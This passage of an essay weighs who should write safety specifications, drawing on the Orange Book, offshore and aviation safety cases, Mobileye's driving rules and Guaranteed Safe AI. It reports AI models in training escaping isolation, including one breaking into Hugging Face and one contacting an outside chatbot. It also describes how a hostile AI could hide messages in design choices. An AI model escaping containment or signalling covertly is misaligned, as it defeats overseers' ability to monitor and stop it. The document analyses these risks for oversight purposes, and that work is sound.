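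This arrangement suits properties that the host can state about its own machine and demand of every program, regardless of the program's purpose. Examples include staying within the permitted memory, respecting the types of stored data and finishing within a limited number of steps. The relying party is also the expert on these properties. In Necula's other case study, on additions to a programming language's runtime system, the compiler's designer writes the policy because they know how the system stores its data.

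The packet-filter policy doesn't require a filter to choose the right packets, so a filter that rejects everything would pass. This wouldn't hurt the host, only the application that supplied the filter. But a climber relying on the ladder program AddMinimumRungs needs the right answer, which a policy about memory wouldn't ensure. Someone would have to specify the right answer for that particular program, and for many programs the developer knows more about what the right answer is than the host does.

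### Late products and a small market

The Orange Book is the main historical test of requirements written by the relying party, and it went badly. According to Anderson, evaluations could take two or three years, so evaluated products were usually one or two generations behind the market. Commercial customers did not want these products, and the defence market stayed small and expensive, which the Orange Book was meant to fix.

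*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives yearly figures that add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, only 15 of them in the top three classes. Some of those were new versions of the same product. Lipner had reviewed the Orange Book while working for the computer maker Digital Equipment, which cancelled its own high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it.

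Supporters of the view can reply that the state was slow at evaluating, but could have written the requirements and left the evaluation to others. Under FIPS 140, independent laboratories do the testing. With proof-carrying code, the host can check a small program in a fraction of a second. But this answers only part of the objection, because disputes over what the requirements meant also delayed Orange Book evaluations, and faster evaluation would not have increased demand. Anderson remarks that a million government computer users cannot impose their will on 500 million users of Windows and Office.

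A relying party that writes the specification also needs some way to make developers meet it. The US government had some success when it told agencies handling national security information to use C2-level systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at that level. Lipner leaves open whether the vendors would have added the same security features anyway.

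### What officials know

Builders usually know more about their products than officials do. The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked on computer security together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people had to apply the book. Evaluators and vendors argued over what counted as a "named object" to which a system must control access. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries. In one entry, "security relevant" covers "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A specification that leaves this much to the evaluator gives a developer little idea of what it must prove.

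Officials also misjudged what users needed. They expected commercial customers to want mandatory controls, but by 1990 it was clear that those customers would not use them. Even in a naval experiment with military messages, a system built on the standard model of such controls proved almost unusable. Officials made this mistake although several of the Orange Book's contributors and reviewers worked for computer makers.

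One reply is that the relying party should specify outcomes and leave the means to the developer. A building's owner can demand that strangers be kept out without knowing how to design a lock. The Orange Book prescribed particular security features, so its failure is weaker evidence against requirements that describe only the harm to prevent.

Deciding who should write the specification also means weighing a relying party's ignorance against a developer's bias. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 systems were safe, and the test the developer chose led the regulator to decide correctly on 70 of the 100. Suppose the regulator writes a cruder test, which passes 10% of unsafe systems and fails 20% of safe ones. The regulator approves 24 of the 30 safe systems and refuses 63 of the 70 unsafe ones, so it decides correctly on 87. A much worse test would lose this advantage. If it passed 30% of unsafe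 systems and failed 40% of safe ones, only 18 of the 39 systems that passed would be safe. The regulator would then ignore the result and refuse every system, which would again be correct for 70. The case for the relying party therefore depends on whether it can write a reasonably accurate test, even if the developer could write a better one.

### Standards that go stale

Like the lock standard that ignored bumping, the Orange Book went out of date. Schaefer, one of its architects, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. Computers were soon connected to networks. An outdated approval can also do harm. Anderson describes how an evaluation process forced hospitals to keep an obsolete and unsafe configuration on their PCs, which attackers then used in the first real distributed denial-of-service attack, a flood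 of traffic from many machines at once.

Ware's task force had anticipated part of this problem by requiring recertification. Murdoch and colleagues would also require it whenever criminals become more capable. Letting vendors write the requirements does not solve the problem either. Only 22% of the certified products that Kaluvuri and colleagues studied were in the programme that extends a Common Criteria certificate to later versions.

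### Whether the author represents the people at risk

A body that writes requirements on behalf of the public may come to serve established companies, which can afford to send staff to the meetings where officials draft a standard and can press for requirements that their products already meet. Many vendors of the Orange Book era had employees who worked full-time on security and evaluation, and some of them influenced the ideas behind the book. But they did not control the result, and Lipner describes their surprise at how evaluators later interpreted the text.

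The state also has its own interests. When doctors persuaded Britain's National Health Service to encrypt its network traffic, the intelligence agency GCHQ wanted products with key escrow, which gives a third party a way to obtain the keys. Patients had no obvious reason to want that. In another of Anderson's cases, a government wrote the specification although other road users bore the risk. France wrote a relaxed protection profile for electronic tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, and had a British laboratory evaluate it. The British government opposed the design but gave way because rejecting the evaluation would have undermined confidence in the Common Criteria. The electronic devices eventually began to replace the more secure paper ones.

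Ware's proposal avoided most of this difficulty because a single agency owned the secrets, ran the computer and controlled the certification. Insurers similarly set standards for burglar alarms and pay for the burglaries. Card payment losses are spread among many parties, and customers have no body of their own to write a protection profile. Murdoch and colleagues propose at least making certification reports public, so that customers' experts could challenge them in court.

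Even well-organised customers would not ask for everything the public needs. Anderson argues that vendors provide less security than a rational customer would want, and that customers want less than would be best for society, because an insecure computer on the internet also harms other people. Buyers writing the specification would have little reason to pay for clauses that protect only strangers.

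## The view that the developer should write the specification and publish it

The engineers who build a system usually know more about it than any official or customer can learn from outside. Some people conclude that the developer should write the specification, provided that it publishes the result so others can look for mistakes.

The developer's knowledge matters most when the technology is new, because other people may not have written any rules for it yet. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, pointed out that the car industry had a standard for faults in hardware and software but none for driving decisions. A self-driving car with no faults could meet that standard and still pull out in front of a lorry. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and they wrote their own specification.

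Fixed rules also become outdated, as the lock standard that did not cover bumping did. A developer can revise its own specification whenever it changes the product, without waiting for a committee.

Another argument is that this approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer must argue that its system is safe and answer any objection a sceptical regulator can think of, and the regulator can withhold approval until it does. With an official list, the developer would be finished once it had met every item, and someone else would have to notice any hazard the list omitted.

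Publishing the specification lets readers challenge its assumptions one at a time. Suppose a proof that a self-driving car is safe assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than a certain rate. Someone who cannot follow the proof can still take an ordinary car to a test track and measure how hard it brakes. If it brakes harder than the proof assumes, everyone can see which line of the specification is wrong.

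### Safety cases since Piper Alpha

The main practice of this kind is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators be required to submit a safety case for each installation. The operator would identify what could cause a major accident and explain how it had controlled each danger, and the regulator would accept or reject the case. The British government put this into law in 1992.

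A safety case usually starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. An operator might claim that its crew would survive a gas explosion. That depends on the smaller claim that the wall around the gas compressors would withstand the blast, and the evidence might be a test on a similar wall. (Piper Alpha's walls could resist fire but not explosions.) The operator therefore decides what counts as safe enough, which explosions to consider and which tests to run, and the regulator has to notice any explosion the operator left out.

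The use of safety cases has spread widely. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste that recommend them. But an operator can satisfy a regulator without showing its safety case to the public, so many operators write the specification without publishing it.

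### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss of the aircraft, says that BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and that another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The inquiry called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded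 that if they had done the work properly, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

This conclusion partly supports the method, since a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. But the people who were best placed to understand the Nimrod missed its main dangers. The developer's self-interest cannot fully explain this, because the ministry that operated the aircraft helped write the safety case.

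The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identifies. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they may never look for evidence that it is dangerous. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs reports research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

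The bias may also affect the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer from the same bias.

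A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another thread on the list, knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. The contributor saw no systematic bias in how the companies approached the two kinds of regulator.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They reject some other criticisms for resting on false premises, such as that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development. They also point out that the questions of whether it works and is worth the cost apply to any safety activity. Settling the dispute would take accident figures from similar industries with and without safety cases; one crash and the impressions of experienced engineers would not be enough.

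Haddon-Cave (2009) wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them, and in a statement on the *Nimrod Review* he welcomed the ministry's plan for "a new approach to Safety Cases". One possible reform is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. The team's confirmation bias would then be useful, because it would lead the team to look for evidence against the developer's conclusion.

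### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

AI companies have begun to borrow the method. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

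In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that the reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

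OpenAI both gathers the safety evidence and decides whether it is good enough. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to convince a regulator that can reject its case. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, but the developers write the frameworks themselves.

One of OpenAI's assumptions, that its strongest models train in isolation from the internet, has already failed. The company had tightened its isolation rule after a research model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 September another model in training found a badly configured part of the network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff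 stopped it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Supporters of developer-written cases can point out that the assumption was specific enough that everyone could see it had failed and OpenAI could repair it. But the model found the hole before any reader of OpenAI's documents did. A published statement that training is offline would not have helped outsiders find it, because they could not inspect the network.

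Some people who worked on safety at OpenAI doubt that the company can do this alone. Three employees whom it dismissed in the autumn of 2026, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme, wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that safety staff at AI companies see risks before anyone else but need outside experts to work out how to address them. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to place independent auditors inside the company. In November, OpenAI announced assessments with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

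Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects the method to fail even if outside auditors judge the cases. The arguments will be complicated and hard to standardise, so auditors could be more lenient with one company than another for reasons unrelated to safety. They will also face great pressure to let development continue. Westover predicts that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". The people who produced the Nimrod's safety case treated it as a similar formality, although the aircraft was familiar and had been flying for 30 years.

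### Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars

Readers can disagree about what a developer has claimed when its safety case is written in ordinary language. Mobileye's specification is mathematical, so readers can calculate the effect of each assumption.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their specification because they thought road tests could not show that a self-driving car was safe. They put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by testing would take more than a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. The testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A developer could also collect its miles on empty roads, where driving is easy.

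Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It consists of five rules, which the paper turns into formulas:

- Do not hit another car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way if others have not given it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

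For the first rule, the rear car must leave enough room to stop even in a specified worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the specification allows. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and during that time it may even be speeding up. It then brakes at no less than a specified rate until it stops. The smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives the distance it covers while braking, and the last gives the distance the front car covers before it stops.

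Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then respond properly, which means it may accelerate at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped.

The proof is by induction. The rear car starts in a safe situation. At the moment the situation becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough for the rear car to stop behind the front one, because the formula defines d that way. A proper response therefore brings the rear car back to a safe gap or to a standstill without a collision, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small. The rear car never hits the front one, provided the front car never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards.

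Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. If everyone on the road kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents.

### Never to blame

Not all real drivers follow the rules, so the theorem for a single car is weaker. A car that follows RSS never causes an accident, but it may still be in one.

No car in traffic can guarantee that it will never crash, though the public would prefer one that could. A car with others on every side has no escape if one of them swerves into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car forbidden to enter such situations would have to stay in the car park. The developer therefore had a good reason to require less in the specification than the public would prefer.

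The weaker promise also suits the developer. A manufacturer has most to fear from crashes that a court blames on its car, whereas a passenger suffers the same injury whoever is at fault. The fifth rule brings their interests closer by requiring the car to take evasive action when someone else drives badly, if it can do so safely.

The theorem also covers only the car's decisions and assumes that the car has seen the road correctly. The paper deals with sensing errors separately, relying on at least two independent systems to detect each object, which greatly reduces the amount of test data needed. If heavy rain could blind both systems at once, they would not be independent and that reduction would disappear.

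### Two distances from one theorem

The values in the formula matter as much as the theorem. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car's response time is 0.5 seconds and its greatest acceleration is 3 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², which means that it loses at most 8 m/s of speed every second. The developer still has to choose how hard the rear car must brake:

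| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the rear car needs to stop | 139.41 m | 98.06 m |
| Distance the front car needs to stop | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Smallest safe gap | 83.16 m | 41.81 m |
| Time to cover that gap at 30 m/s | 2.8 s | 1.4 s |

The theorem holds for both values, so a developer can halve the gap without changing the proof. The developer has commercial reasons to do so. If every car is five metres long and keeps the smallest safe gap, one lane can carry about 2,300 cars an hour with the shorter gap but only about 1,200 with the longer one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want driving that is "agile" and does not block traffic. They also justify the higher braking rate with the fair technical point that a robotic car can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

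Suppose the developer chooses 6 m/s² as the minimum braking rate, but on a wet road the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s². In the worst case it hits the stationary front car at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it covers only cars that brake at 6 m/s² or more.

Now suppose the road is dry and the rear car does everything RSS requires, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s, or 42 km/h. This crash doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the front car braked harder than the theorem assumes and the rear car is not to blame.

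A developer could rule out the second crash by assuming that the front car might stop instantly. The safe gap would then be the rear car's full stopping distance, which is 98 metres even at the higher braking rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally under it. They conclude that regulation should set the values, which determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

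### What happened after publication

Other researchers worked on RSS, often on one assumption at a time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites a study that calibrated the model against records of real driving, another that extended it to cars with uncertain perception, and a third that considered swerving as a way to avoid a collision. There is also a software library that implements the rules.

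Some critics objected to the form of the specification. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argued that Mobileye had stated the equations of motion precisely but had not put the rules into formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. It supplied a version in a logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) put the rules for cars driving one behind another into a theorem prover and proved that the cars do not collide. The researchers also turned the model into a program and compared it with simulated driving, so that a failure in the simulation could expose a mistake in the model.

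Mobileye also revised its paper, replacing "blame time" with the more neutral "Danger Threshold time" in all but two places. The renaming did not change the theorem's guarantee.

In 2022 the IEEE, an engineering association, issued IEEE 2846. This standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must consider, including how hard the car in front might brake. A developer who follows it has to make an assumption about braking. But the standard does not set the values of these assumptions, so it would allow either of the two gaps in the example.

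Publication also gave Mobileye influence over the rules for its competitors. Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye, chaired the group that wrote the standard. Other companies took part, and the standard does not require anyone to use RSS. But a developer that publishes first can still shape which questions a standard covers.

### How far publication disciplines the author

The history of RSS supports the claim that readers can find and repair gaps in a published specification. But RSS is probably an unusually favorable case, because the model is short and mathematically interesting, and many university researchers were already studying the problem it addresses. A security target under the Common Criteria, which a vendor writes for one version of one product, is unlikely to attract as many readers.

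Readers also need the values that the developer uses, which a developer could withhold even if it published a good model. Someone who knows the formula but not the braking rate used in a particular car cannot tell whether that car will keep 83 metres or 42 metres from the car in front.

Even readers who have all the values may be unable to make the developer change them. In the persuasion game, the regulator knew exactly how the developer's test worked and still approved 30 unsafe systems in every 100. Similarly, a developer that has chosen 6 m/s² has decided how much risk other people should bear in exchange for faster traffic, and a critic can't expose that decision as a mathematical error.

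Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose dividing the work to deal with this. The developer writes the formula and proves the theorem, which takes expert knowledge, and a regulator sets the braking rates. A regulator worried about wet roads could choose 4 m/s² without redoing the proof, and the developer would have to build a car that keeps 83 metres away.

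## The view that no written specification can yet carry the claim

Mobileye could leave the braking rates to a regulator because both would agree that the specification has to prevent collisions, and a collision either happens or doesn't. An AI system that gives medical advice, writes software and sends emails for its user can do harm in ways that nobody has listed. Some researchers therefore think that neither the developer nor a regulator could yet write an adequate specification for such a system, and that it is too early to argue about which of them should.

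Rozier (2016), a researcher in formal methods, called specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas and Nowroozi (2026) reviewed research on agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's plans across a whole task. On one benchmark, language models translated requests from ordinary language into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the right meaning. A proof based on any of the other translations would apply to a different task from the one requested.

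### Guaranteed Safe AI

The critics mostly have one proposal in mind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system, and that its developer should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. Three components produce it:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world around it.
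- The safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and the world model. If the check succeeds, it issues a certificate that other people can check for themselves.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres and now contains 80. According to the world model, the pump adds 5 cubic metres an hour and rain adds at most 1. The specification requires that the tank never overflows. If the system proposes to pump for three hours, the verifier calculates that the tank will contain at most 80 + 3 × (5 + 1) = 98 cubic metres and issues a certificate. If the system proposes four hours, the maximum is 104, and the verifier rejects the plan.

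The world model is an attempt to write down E, the facts about the environment, so that the verifier can use them. The certificate can put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of proving perfect safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 is no specification at all, and Level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every situation. The levels in between put different people, and sometimes machines, in charge of what "safe" means:

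| Level | Form of the specification | Who or what settles its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The verdicts of a panel | The human judges on it |
| 2 | Ordinary language | An AI system that nobody can inspect |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | The people who write the rules |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | The writers of the logic and the training of the networks |
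| 5 | Formal parts written by AI | The people who audit each part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety in general | The people who write the rules |

Under the proposal, developers bear the burden of proof once a system is risky enough. They would state all their assumptions, and a regulator or the public could challenge any that seemed unacceptable. The specification should encode "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". This resembles proof-carrying code, with the public taking the host's role, except that a host can publish its policy without consulting anyone. The definition of a guaranteed safe system does not specify who would deliberate or how to settle disagreements.

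Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since put £59 million into a programme along these lines. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes six teams that study how to align specifications with societal values. The question remains open, and in the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann asks how choices about acceptable risk can be legitimate for the people they affect.

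Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that some specifications would be very hard to write. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

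A specification can use a measure that is easier to check than harm itself, but that measure may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. For example, if a specification treats the words "consult a doctor" as a sign of safe advice, a system can add those words to any advice, including unsafe advice.

### Moving the difficulty into the world model

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that the proposal doesn't solve the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince everyone else that the world model matches the world. In the water tank example, a storm that adds 2 cubic metres an hour would bring the tank to 80 + 3 × (5 + 2) = 101 cubic metres, and it would overflow even though the plan had a valid certificate.

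Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, says he likes formal verification but complains that some papers claim too much for it. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by listing their worries and asking why each would or would not happen. A world model requires much of the same work, but the certificate at the end can make the answer look more certain than the assumptions behind it.

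His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, that machines for making DNA should have to verify that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what all the DNA in the human body is.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains an easy and a hard version of this idea. The easy one is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A verifier could compare each order with a list, so nobody would have to define harm. The hard one is an AI system that verifies that a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" is below some limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is convincing against the hard version but weak against the easy one, which would guarantee much less.

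### The absence of proofs about physical machines

Another objection is that engineers have proved properties of software that runs inside physical machines, but no car or drone on sale comes with a proof that it will never hurt anyone. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on the hardware and on conditions on Mars. Nobody sells a proof that a drone could not crash, though it would be worth a lot of money, which suggests that nobody can produce one yet.

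This argument is good evidence about proofs of overall safety. It is weaker evidence about what will be possible later, because the effort that proofs require may explain part of the gap, and AI is greatly reducing that effort. However, making proofs easier does not improve a model of Martian weather.

A buyer who has a sound proof about a machine still needs to know that the proof describes the machine they are using. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot see which system is answering. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, since anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

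### Systems that have no specification, or too many

These objections mostly concern the world model. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues that most software has no specification. The author imagines aliens who will spare humanity if it verifies GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. This would be enormously expensive, but people know how to do it, because a compiler's output should behave as the original program specifies. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, nobody would know what to prove.

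According to Galois, useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating system kernels have specifications like this, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification.

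Most other systems have too many partial specifications, which contradict one another. A client may hand over two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When the verifiers find that the system does something the document rules out, the client may say that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed it six months ago. When asked whether a new specification should allow some behaviour, clients often say they have never thought about the situation.

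That reply is a problem for every view about authorship. Comparing how faithfully developers and relying parties would write down W, the thing the relying party wants, assumes that W exists. If the relying party has not yet decided what it wants, having it write the specification will not produce W. According to the article, AI will make proofs easy to produce, but engineers will then be stuck because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

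Galois learned this from PDF, even though the document format has a well-maintained written standard. People tend to blame the reading program when a file won't open, so every program repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Two programs may therefore show different contents for the same file. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not say whether most of the files were good or bad.

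The company spent several years on a formal specification of PDF for DARPA, the US defence research agency, working closely with the association that maintains the standard. The result neither describes what real PDF programs do nor sets out what they should do. The developers were competent and had no obvious reason to want a weak specification, so their difficulty supports the view that the main obstacle was not who wrote it.

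The title overstates the case, as the article's own list of successes shows. PDF may also be unusually hard to specify because people had already made vast numbers of faulty files. The designers of a new format could write the specification first and reject any file that broke it. Galois expects that this would not be worthwhile for most systems.

### What the defenders' reply answers

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI have published replies to most of these objections. They completely answer one, the objection that nobody can reason formally about the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. The verifier does not have to reason about those numbers. In the water tank example, it checks the pumping plan, as it would if a person had written the plan.

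They also reply that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage, because a resident who doubts the tank's certificate can look up the rainfall records. But an explicit assumption can still be false, so the reply does not show that anyone can build a good enough model of a complicated environment.

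Their main answer to that problem is that a model can be reliable without being exact. It can allow for a range of possible behaviour, and the verifier can require the system to be safe throughout that range. Mobileye's rules already work this way, since they cover every braking rate for the car in front up to a stated maximum. The engineers of the water tank could allow for up to 20 cubic metres of rain an hour. The verifier would then approve at most 48 minutes of pumping, because 80 + 0.8 × (5 + 20) = 100.

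A wider range makes the guarantee safer but the system less useful. This trade is sensible when engineers know roughly how bad things can get, as they do with rain. Nobody can set such a limit on what people might do after reading a chatbot's answer. If the model allows for anything, only a chatbot that never answers can pass. The supporters accept that the method is a poor fit for chatbots and recommend it for systems such as power grids and supply chains.

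Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence, because the proof does not supply it.

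This is one reason the supporters want short periods of operation, with a fresh check before each new one. They also want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. The verifier would then only need to show that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state. A power station has such a state, but there may not be one after someone has followed harmful advice.

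Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest, less persuasively, that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might approve.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a similar research agenda, concedes that no world model can anticipate every new situation in an open world. It proposes that a language model and a verifier build new models while the system is running. That might help the system adapt, but an AI would then be writing the assumptions behind its own safety proof, and nobody relying on the proof would have time to review them.

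### How far the ambition has narrowed

Dalrymple himself now describes a limited role for such guarantees. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that people could build safety cases for using powerful AI in narrow applications, where humans can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. He would keep the AI in a sealed environment and give it only problems with a single correct answer.

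One of Dalrymple's examples is a design for a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs might qualify, and a hostile AI could hide a message in its choice among them. If 1,000 details of the design had two acceptable options each, the choice could carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Dalrymple would therefore add perhaps 50 tie-breaking criteria, such as the smoothest shape, until only one design remained. The AI could then only supply that design or withhold it.

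Dalrymple is asking for what *DafnyCert* calls a technically strong specification. That deals with hidden messages, but the criteria could still single out the wrong mask. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly account for 5% to 12% of GDP. He also said the programme's tools for building world models were still theoretical.

ARIA's programme has changed too. According to Ammann, it originally set out to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". She now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme's first focus is cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. ARIA attributes the change to politics and the speed of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments about specifications, but the programme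 has still moved towards the kind of system that Galois considers easiest to specify.

### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reaches a similar view from the claims that AI companies make. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what companies say about the risk of humans losing control of AI is "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, if a company says that its monitoring greatly reduces this risk, an auditor cannot check the claim without knowing how large the risk was before, how the company measured it and which models the claim covers.

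Companies publish results on tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks talk of auditing safety cases puts "the cart before the horse". She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risk, find inventive ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

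She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence along with the verdict:

- AI companies could learn from one another. Competitors find it hard, legally and socially, to share details in private, so their researchers read each other's public reports. These seldom contain enough detail for another company to copy a safety measure and find out whether it works.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from fast progress, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
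- Readers could judge the investigators. If investigators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they were competent or whether the company chose them because they were friendly.

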